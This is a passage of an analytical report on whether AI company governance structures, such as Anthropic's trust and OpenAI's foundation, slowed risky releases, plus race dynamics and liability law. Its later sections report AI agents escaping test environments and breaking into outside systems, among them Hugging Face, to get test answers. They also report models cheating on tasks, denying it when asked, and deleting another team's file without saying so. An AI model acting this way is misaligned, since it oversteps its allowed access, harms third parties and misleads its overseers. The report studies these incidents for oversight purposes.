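Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. KSL reports that even if the share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak, because those provisions let directors balance profit and public benefit almost however they like. An owner who could appoint most of the board could easily find directors who preferred profit.

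### Concentrated power and a mission that is hard to measure

Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it gives a small group great influence over a technology many people use. Seven founders and a few trustees who elect one another can together choose every director, while users have no vote and investors' votes rarely matter.

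Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some of the usual requirements for independent committees. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on its nominating and governance committee. She can't pick most of the directors, because the trust makes the final choice for its own seats, but she has a formal role in deciding who is suitable to supervise her and her brother.

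Supporters see the founders' control as the purpose of the arrangement. Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and investors who disagree can invest elsewhere. This argument is persuasive as a defence against short-term shareholders. But it is circular as a reason to rely on the founders for safety, because it assumes they will keep judging the danger well while they race competitors and hold billions of dollars of shares. The trust exists because that assumption might fail, yet the override lets the founders bypass the trust if they have their staff's support.

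Another objection, from Fried and Reiter, is that guardians can't be held to a mission nobody can measure. Anthropic has partly answered it. The PBC statute requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, whereas Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is public, due annually and ends with a commentary from the trust. The report sets out five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making AI safety a universal practice backed by law.

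These aims are clearer than "the benefit of humanity", but Anthropic chose them and judges its own progress. Some also depend on governments, so missing them wouldn't show that the company or its trustees had done badly. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei reports that people used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. That is a real benefit and easy to count, but nobody can count the disasters a model might have caused, so a report of this kind will tend to make the benefits look more solid than the risks.

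The trustees would find it easier to question such a report if more of them had worked on AI safety. Anthropic wants the trust to include that expertise, but none of the four current trustees became known for work in the field. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The board's committee on safety and risk also lacked members known for AI safety work in October, when it consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

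This may matter less than it seems. Trustees choose directors and don't test models, so independence and good judgment of people could be their most useful qualities. Bernanke led an institution that politicians regularly pressed to change course, and Narasimhan's industry can't sell a drug until regulators are satisfied with its trials. But when safety researchers disagree about whether a test result is alarming, people without technical knowledge have to decide whom to believe, and most of the experts they can easily ask work for the company. Paul Christiano, a trustee until April 2024, could have helped with that. He left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

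## Have these structures stopped or delayed risky AI releases?

Nobody has yet shown that a trust, foundation or board committee blocked the release of a profitable AI model that an ordinary company would have released. The closest known case is at OpenAI, where the Foundation's safety committee formally asked the company to delay two models. Anthropic has given up money out of caution more than once, but its executives seem to have made those decisions without prompting from the trust.

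### What would count as evidence

A convincing case would be a release that a governance body delayed or blocked, at some loss to the company, when an ordinary company in the same position would probably have gone ahead.

A dramatic act of caution can be weak evidence about a company's governance if most companies would have done the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's structure makes it more careful and that the structure has no effect. Anthropic then holds back a model. If an ordinary company would have done so 60% of the time and a more careful one 80% of the time, the odds that the structure makes Anthropic more careful rise only to 4 to 3, or 57%. If the figures were 5% and 30%, the odds would rise to 6 to 1, or 86%.

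The public record is also uneven. Companies announce their own restraint, while news of hurried releases usually comes from former employees and journalists. A structure can prevent a risky release without leaving a record, because managers may never propose a release they expect directors to block.

| Decision | Who made it | Effect on the company | Did the structure matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its first chatbot private, 2022 | Founders | Gave up a possible lead over ChatGPT | Probably not |
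| Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft | Avoided waiting for a safety review | It failed |
| OpenAI shortens the testing of GPT-4o, 2024 | Executives | Launched on schedule | No sign of it |
| OpenAI allows looser safeguards if rivals have them, 2025 | Company leadership | Kept its freedom to compete | No sign of it |
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause, 2026 | Executives and the board | Kept its freedom to compete, lost some trust | It did not prevent the change |
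| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Chief executive | Put a $200 million contract at risk and led to a blacklisting | Perhaps, by protecting him |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Management | Gave up about two months of wider sales | Unclear |
| OpenAI's safety committee requests two delays, dates unpublished | Safety committee | Unpublished | Yes, if the delays were costly |

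### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company said in a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety that it had used Claude for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It launched Claude in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot looks very expensive now, but in spring 2022 nobody knew what a chatbot would be worth. Even OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic was about a year old and would have struggled to serve millions of users. Its trust did not exist until 2023, so it cannot have required the founders to wait.

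Google made a similar choice without any special governance structure when it kept its capable chatbot, LaMDA, from general use. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had told staff the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers would damage its reputation. Google was protecting a profitable search engine, while the smaller company was worried about speeding up AI development.

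### Claude Mythos

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is much better documented. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic explains in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, that this skill could help attackers as well as defenders. It therefore gave the model only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence.

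Anthropic's release decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic had concluded that those risks remained low. Its description of the decision does not mention the board or the trust. Staff spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before colleagues could use an early version widely, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, made the final judgment on how the model changed the company's risk assessment.

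On 9 June, less than three months after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos called Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it was the same underlying model, with safeguards that pass risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker one. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that several hundred organisations had access to Mythos by then, and that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing.

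The quick release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the statement, thought the danger credible and the delay reasonable. The quick release could still be a sign of commercial pressure, especially as Anthropic had at first considered the model too dangerous for the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Whether the new safeguards were good enough by June is a technical question, and it can't be settled by the length of the delay.

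The restriction probably cost Anthropic a significant amount of money. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, so second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion. At that rate, each 1% of sales lost to the restriction over two months was worth nearly $80 million.

Even so, an ordinary company might also have held Mythos back from general release. Axios reports that the model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in Windows. A developer that gave such a tool to everybody could expect lawsuits and anger from governments and customers, since its customers run the software under attack. OpenAI also limits its most capable hacking models to vetted users, so a developer can reach this decision without a trust like Anthropic's, though OpenAI isn't an ordinary company either. The Mythos decision is therefore weak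 evidence about what the trust adds, though it is good evidence that Anthropic's managers will accept a short delay when the danger is obvious and immediate.

### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic took a larger risk while negotiating a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). When the disagreement became public in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* describes as effectively blacklisting it from government contracts.

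Anthropic sued. In March federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, and in August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation under another law.

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, worth little more than a day's revenue by the third quarter. The blacklisting was far more dangerous because it could scare off other customers and turn the government that regulates the company against it. Anthropic's later share prospectus still warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

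This is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting a serious commercial risk over how customers may use its models. Many companies would have dropped the exceptions, or accepted vaguer ones, when the government threatened to punish them, but some might not have. In 2018 Google, an ordinary company, decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested.

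Fortune attributes the refusal to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rather than to the trust or the board. The structure may still have helped him, because the directors of a public benefit corporation can openly weigh the harm of mass surveillance against lost sales. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the dispute drew investors' attention to this status and might lead some of them to value the shares less. But nobody has reported that investors pressed Amodei to give in, and they valued the company at $965 billion in May, while the dispute was still unresolved, so he may not have needed protection from shareholders.

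The refusal also concerned how Claude could be used, not whether to release a model. Claude was already on sale, and Anthropic did not have to delay anything or let a competitor get ahead technically. Its conduct in the dispute is therefore weak evidence of whether it would hold back its best model for six months.

### Haste at OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint safety board to review important releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft began testing an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied his account, then confirmed it.

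OpenAI's nonprofit directors had full legal control of OpenAI, but nobody told them that its largest investor had given users an unreviewed model. According to a 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, they found out by chance when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting and asked about it. The episode was one of several that weakened their trust in Sam Altman before they dismissed him in November 2023.

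OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Its executives had set the date first and fitted the safety tests around it. Employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began on 14 May.

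The nonprofit controlled OpenAI throughout, and nothing in these accounts suggests that its directors tried to change the launch date. They set up their safety committee on 28 May, fifteen days after the launch. The committee has since asked for two delays, so the later arrangement seems to work better than the earlier one. But a delay could mean a week spent finishing paperwork or three months spent repairing a dangerous model.

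Shareholders could not force either decision by a vote. Microsoft wanted to improve a search engine that had always trailed Google's, and OpenAI wanted to upstage Google. An ordinary company would have had the same motives, and the nonprofit's control of OpenAI did not remove them.

OpenAI changed its policy in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI's leadership makes decisions under this policy, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. The clause has conditions, and it did not by itself put a dangerous model on sale. Still, it shows that a mission-controlled company wanted the same freedom to respond to competitors as any other business would.

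### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, named dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model would need before acquiring them. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always included an exception, and Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI, which has a very different structure, adopted a similar clause six months later.

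The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the month Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon became public. It removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but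 will not necessarily delay.

These promises apply when Anthropic is safely ahead and can wait without losing much, or when everyone else is already being careful. They do not cover the situation that worries people most, in which several developers are roughly level and one of them is careless. They also did not apply in April, because Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not meet the definition.

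Anthropic can still choose to pause. It updated its policy in April to make this explicit after readers found the wording unclear, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover. Outsiders could have caught Anthropic breaking a promise to pause, but they can't check whether it has strongly considered pausing.

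Anthropic replaced a broad promise, which already had a large exception, with two narrow promises and a statement of intent. It did not lower its existing protections, and it still commits to maintaining its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. The old policy would have required stronger security against theft by well-equipped governments for more powerful models, but the new policy makes this a recommendation for the whole industry.

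### Was the change a retreat?

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one developer would hand the lead to others. Anthropic (2026) adds that tests of dangerous capabilities were ambiguous, so the company could seldom prove that a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could provide some of the protection it might need later. It cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that the highest level of security for AI models was "currently not possible".

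Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. They also thought Anthropic would probably never have paused. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept, though they accept that dropping the promise makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely.

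Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises. Even Williams and Freund, who sympathise with the change, say that Anthropic had let people believe the promise to pause was binding.

The timing supports the critics. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. That threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced it with a much higher threshold, doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had also loosened a security requirement in May 2025, the same month it first applied the relevant safeguards to some of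 its models.

A written rule can still change what engineers work on, even if it never stops a launch. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons. The filters have been running since May 2025.

The trust had no power to prevent the change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. For most releases, the two executives also make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks properly. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval before releasing its most capable models, which would be a small burden on the company.

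But the new policy did give the trust an important power. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the risk assessment. Since April, the trust can also demand that outside experts review the assessment, and it must approve the choice of experts. These powers would apply to the decisions in which competition puts the most pressure on the company. However, the company's own experts draft the assessment and the two executives approve it, so they could avoid the approval requirement by arguing that the model is safe enough without comparing it to other companies' models.

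### Break-ins at four companies

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems while companies were testing them. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done something similar, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

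A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Google and Meta are ordinary companies under their founders' voting control. All four companies failed to keep their tests away from other people's computers, so neither a foundation nor a trust was enough to prevent this kind of accident.

The number of incidents at each company doesn't show which was most careless. A company that runs more tests will have more accidents, and one that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them. Anthropic's four disclosures could mean that its controls were worse than Meta's, or that it searched more thoroughly.

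The incidents expose a gap in the governance arrangements. Most of the powers described so far apply to the release of a finished model, but these models did their damage before anyone had to approve a release. A committee that can stop a launch cannot prevent harm during a test it does not know about. Anthropic's policy covers some models that only its own staff use, but the company publishes its full risk assessments every three to six months, and a badly configured test can go wrong within hours.

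### Which companies' models cheat?

Tests by outsiders allow a fairer comparison because every company faces the same tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to finish ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results for 20 models, published in December, differed very widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free some storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

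The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's models cheated in 4.1% of runs and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

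These results seem to favor unusual structures, since the two companies with mission guardians ranked highest. SpaceXAI's result also fits, because its predecessor xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, xAI was still claiming that status in court a year later.

But corporate form can't explain the gap of almost 55 percentage points between Google's two models, which were made under the same owners, directors and legal duties. That gap is much larger than the one of about 7 points between Gemini 4 Neon and the best model from OpenAI, which has a different corporate form. Google sells its Flash models as fast and cheap, and it may have put less effort into training this one not to cheat.

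Honest agents are also good for business, because a customer whose agent deletes another team's files will complain or leave. A company that cared only about profit would therefore want a low score on this test, so the result is weak evidence of how companies treat dangers to outsiders. Gray Swan's tests of whether users can trick a model into helping with chemical weapons are more relevant. Single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. But companies also have a business reason to prevent this misuse, because it could damage their reputations.

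None of these tests measures whether a company would delay a model, protect it from theft or keep its own experiments under control. OpenAI had the best score on cheating in December, five months after its agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The newer model may be better behaved, but a finished model's score doesn't show how carefully its developer handled earlier versions.

### Founders, profit, law and luck

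The beliefs of Anthropic's leaders explain much of its record, even apart from its trust. Its founders left OpenAI to start a company devoted to safety, kept their first chatbot private before the trust existed, and refused the Pentagon's terms themselves. People with such beliefs are also the most likely to set up a trust, so the beliefs may explain both the trust and the caution. OpenAI's history also suggests that the people in charge matter. The nonprofit controlled the company before and after November 2023, but one set of directors dismissed the chief executive and the next let him launch GPT-4o on a hurried schedule. If leaders' beliefs drive these decisions, a structure affects releases mainly by determining who is in charge and for how long.

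Commercial advantage could explain several of the cases just as simply. Restricting Mythos avoided a scandal and made the model look extraordinarily powerful, shortly before Anthropic sold it to the public at double its usual price. A reputation for principle also helps the company recruit researchers who could work anywhere. Commercial advantage is a weaker explanation for the Pentagon dispute, because a company thinking only of profit would be unlikely to fight its own government over two exceptions. Anthropic may have expected to gain from the publicity, but relying on that would have been reckless.

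Regulation better explains why the companies resemble one another than why Anthropic restricted Mythos in April. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union have since written such frameworks into law. Ordinary companies now publish the kind of policy that once seemed to set Anthropic apart. But in early June the American government had still not decided whether to require developers to share new models with it before release, so the decision to restrict Mythos was largely Anthropic's own.

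Models from the two developers with mission guardians may have taken the first seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test by luck. Models from the same developer share staff and training methods, so those places amount to two successes rather than seven. At least seven developers took part. Seven developers form 21 possible pairs, so if corporate form made no difference, these two would still take the top two places about once in 21 tries. That is unusual, but Gray Swan publishes 17 such tests, so one of them might well produce a striking pattern by chance.

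OpenAI could provide much better evidence than any of this by publishing details of the two occasions when its safety committee asked for a delay. Outsiders would need to know which models were involved, what the committee had found, how long each delay lasted and whether the company had otherwise been ready to launch. Both models may now be obsolete, so the commercial reasons for secrecy are probably weak.

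## Can one company's restraint last when its rivals do not hold back?

A trust or foundation controls only its own company. If that company holds back a model, customers can buy a similar one from a competitor. Even a board with no impatient shareholders may therefore conclude that waiting would lose the company a lot of business without making anyone safer.

### How rivals reduce each other's care

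Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, c, which is its speed without precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that s is the chance of avoiding disaster, and that a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

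If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster when e is 1.

When every team knows how capable the others are, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ to overtake. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it will overtake if s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. If e is 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% risk of disaster, and one who is 0.1 ahead accepts 90%.

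If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Average risk if they know all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
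| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. The danger also increases when teams know their positions in the race, a result the researchers call surprising. Teams with this information take the greatest risks when the race is close, and close races are common in the model.

These risks are so high because, with μ at 1, taking full safety precautions slows a team by as much as the gap in speed between the best possible team and the worst. If μ were 10, skill would matter much more, and even two bitter enemies who knew nothing about each other would take full precautions. The danger of a real race depends heavily on how much time safety work takes, which can't be learned from the model.

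### When both companies would rather wait

Two companies can fall into the same trap even if neither wants to harm the other. In a simple example, each is worth $500 billion if both finish testing their models. If only one releases early, it takes $60 billion of value from the other. An early release by one or both creates a 5% chance of a disaster that ruins both companies. The table shows each company's expected value in billions of dollars.

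| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 500, B 500 | A 418, B 532 |
| **A releases early** | A 532, B 418 | A 475, B 475 |

A is better off releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release early and get $475 billion each, though both would have preferred $500 billion.

A greater danger can make mutual restraint possible, but it doesn't guarantee it. If the chance of disaster is 20%, releasing alone is worth only $448 billion, so a company that trusts its rival to wait will wait too. But if the rival will release anyway, waiting is worth $352 billion and releasing $400 billion. The company faces the risk of disaster either way, so a worse disaster doesn't deter it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes such a race, in which the fear of coming second leads players to act as if the danger weren't there, however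 large it is.

Real companies can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop for good, each unsure whether the other is rational enough to do the same. They race until disaster strikes if trust is low, and very probably stop if it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. Delays in seeing a rival's actions are dangerous because a firm that stops may wait too long for the other to notice and follow.

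In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and resume development while safety research catches up. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or the discount rate is lower, since patient firms put more weight on the future profits that a disaster would end. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because the longer a firm can hide a new capability, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. This is compatible with the result of Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams choose once and can't react. Information helps those teams see when cutting corners will win, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back.

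*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the first example, if an early release took only $20 billion from the rival, releasing alone would be worth $494 billion, and each company would wait as long as it expected the other to wait. Executives who exaggerate the prize can therefore start a race that the actual payoffs don't justify.

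### Does one careful company make a difference?

Suppose a careful company's new model carries a 1% risk of disaster. If the company holds it back, there is a 90% chance that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model instead. Waiting then reduces the risk only to 0.9%. If the competitor's model would carry a 2% risk, waiting raises the risk from 1% to 1.8%. This is the usual argument against acting alone, and it assumes the competitor would launch only if the careful company held back. If the competitor would have launched anyway, waiting removes one of two dangers.

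Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a different defence of careful companies, which he calls a "race to the top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Competitors can copy safety methods that a company publishes, and its reports on risk help the public and governments oversee the industry. Good practices also attract staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

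That account comes from an interested party, but the spread of safety frameworks like Anthropic's to other companies, and then into law, gives it some support. The best answer to the charge that one company's care is wasted is that a voluntary practice can become law, which binds careless companies too. Customer pressure is less reliable, because customers reward only the kinds of safety they can see.

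Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead on safety by leading the industry also makes everybody go faster. Amodei admits this tension and accepts that a company can set an example from second place. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' practices, but expects its lead to allow less than a month of extra safety work when it matters most.

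### Making every company pay

A law can change both companies' payoffs at once. An expected penalty of more than $32 billion for releasing early would make waiting the better choice for each company if the other also waited, and a penalty above $57 billion would make it the better choice whatever the other did.

Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, can impose that penalty only for accidents that the company can survive. The disaster in this example would already ruin both companies, so neither could pay for all the harm, which is the judgment-proof problem again.

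In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge companies for catastrophic risk when a smaller, related accident comes before them. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $500 million. It also has a one-in-20 chance of causing a warning accident that does $100 million of harm. If the warning accident happened, a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages (500 million ÷ 0.05) to the $100 million. The company would therefore expect to pay for the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe, while it still had the money.

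American law would first have to change substantially. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that condition. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the actual harm would be constitutional, and this award is a hundred times the harm. A judge would also need to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. And a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident first to serve as a warning.

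Compulsory insurance would make companies pay before any accident and give insurers a reason to inspect them. America's nuclear industry has had a version of it since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, about $15 billion in all. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides who pays the rest. Because it caps what operators owe, the Act is a subsidy as well as a safeguard. Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, many times what the American pool could cover.

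The pool does give each operator a financial interest in its neighbours' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 damaged public trust in all the operators, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies, and the industry's mutual insurer takes its ratings into account. The institute is effective partly because a government regulator can close a plant that ignores it.

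AI developers would find this harder to copy. When the institute began, most electricity companies served separate regions, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. There are also few of them to share the losses from a disaster. If five companies each pledged $50 billion, the pool would cover 5% of a $5 trillion loss.

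### What a fine is worth

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish whistleblowers. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. The law's main effect must therefore come from publicity and from what officials learn.

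The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue, which comes to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion and about $2 billion for one with $68 billion.

Whether fines deter a company depends on how much it gains by breaking the rules. If the company with $68 billion of revenue can launch a month early and earn 10% more that month, it gains about $570 million. A fine of about $2 billion would stop it if the fine were certain, but not if the chance of being fined were one in four, because the expected cost would then be only about $510 million. If the early launch could win a market for years, as in the payoff table, even a guaranteed fine would be too small. The Commission's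 power to remove a model from the European market is a greater threat. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it nearly $14 billion.

### Strine's case for outside rules

Leo Strine spent years judging whether directors had done their duty, later as chief justice of Delaware. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) argues that regulation, rather than boards, has to come first, because companies have a long record of profiting from new products that harmed people, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and opioids. He rejects as "nonsense" the description, common among lawyers, of shareholders as the people who get paid last, after everyone with a claim on the company, since shareholders often collect their profits long before the victims sue, and keep them.

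Competition makes restraint harder to sustain. Strine compares a badly regulated market to a football match with a weak referee, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. Good directors at one company can't fix this. He also wants better boards, with a committee that understands the company's main business risks, but as a supplement to regulation.

Strine favours strict liability for companies that use AI, at least at first. Later the law might let a company defend itself with reliable evidence that its system was safe. He would also let victims pursue a subsidiary's parent companies until they reach one that can pay, and if none can, its individual investors. Making investors liable would do more than any trust to make shareholders care about tail risk, but it would abolish their limited liability, and companies might struggle to raise money at all. Strine's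 examples are mostly unfair loan decisions, driverless cars and faked images, where there is a victim who can sue, and a catastrophe would be a much harder test of his scheme.

Amodei also wants both regulation and liability, but he wants the liability to be milder. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he favours a negligence rule, under which a careful company pays nothing.

One objection to outside rules is that they arrive too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. A law that names particular tests may be out of date by the time it takes effect, but one that gives an agency power to act can last longer. A second objection is that the companies will write the rules. Strine agrees that this is a danger, and would require American companies to get approval from a large majority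 of shareholders for any political spending.

Foreign rivals are the hardest to restrain. Strine fears that small countries will compete to host AI companies by shielding them from liability, and he wants the rich democracies to act together. Joint action could restrain a company that needs to sell in those democracies, but it would do little about a laboratory that a hostile government funds for its own purposes.

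### The 2026 proposals to slow down

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Anthropic made conditional support for a pause its formal position in June, in *When AI builds itself*. AI was already writing most of the company's code, and Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause development before models could build their own successors. It expected to join a pause if other leading developers stopped in a way that outsiders could verify. It argued that pausing alone "accomplishes much less" because it would only change who was in the lead.

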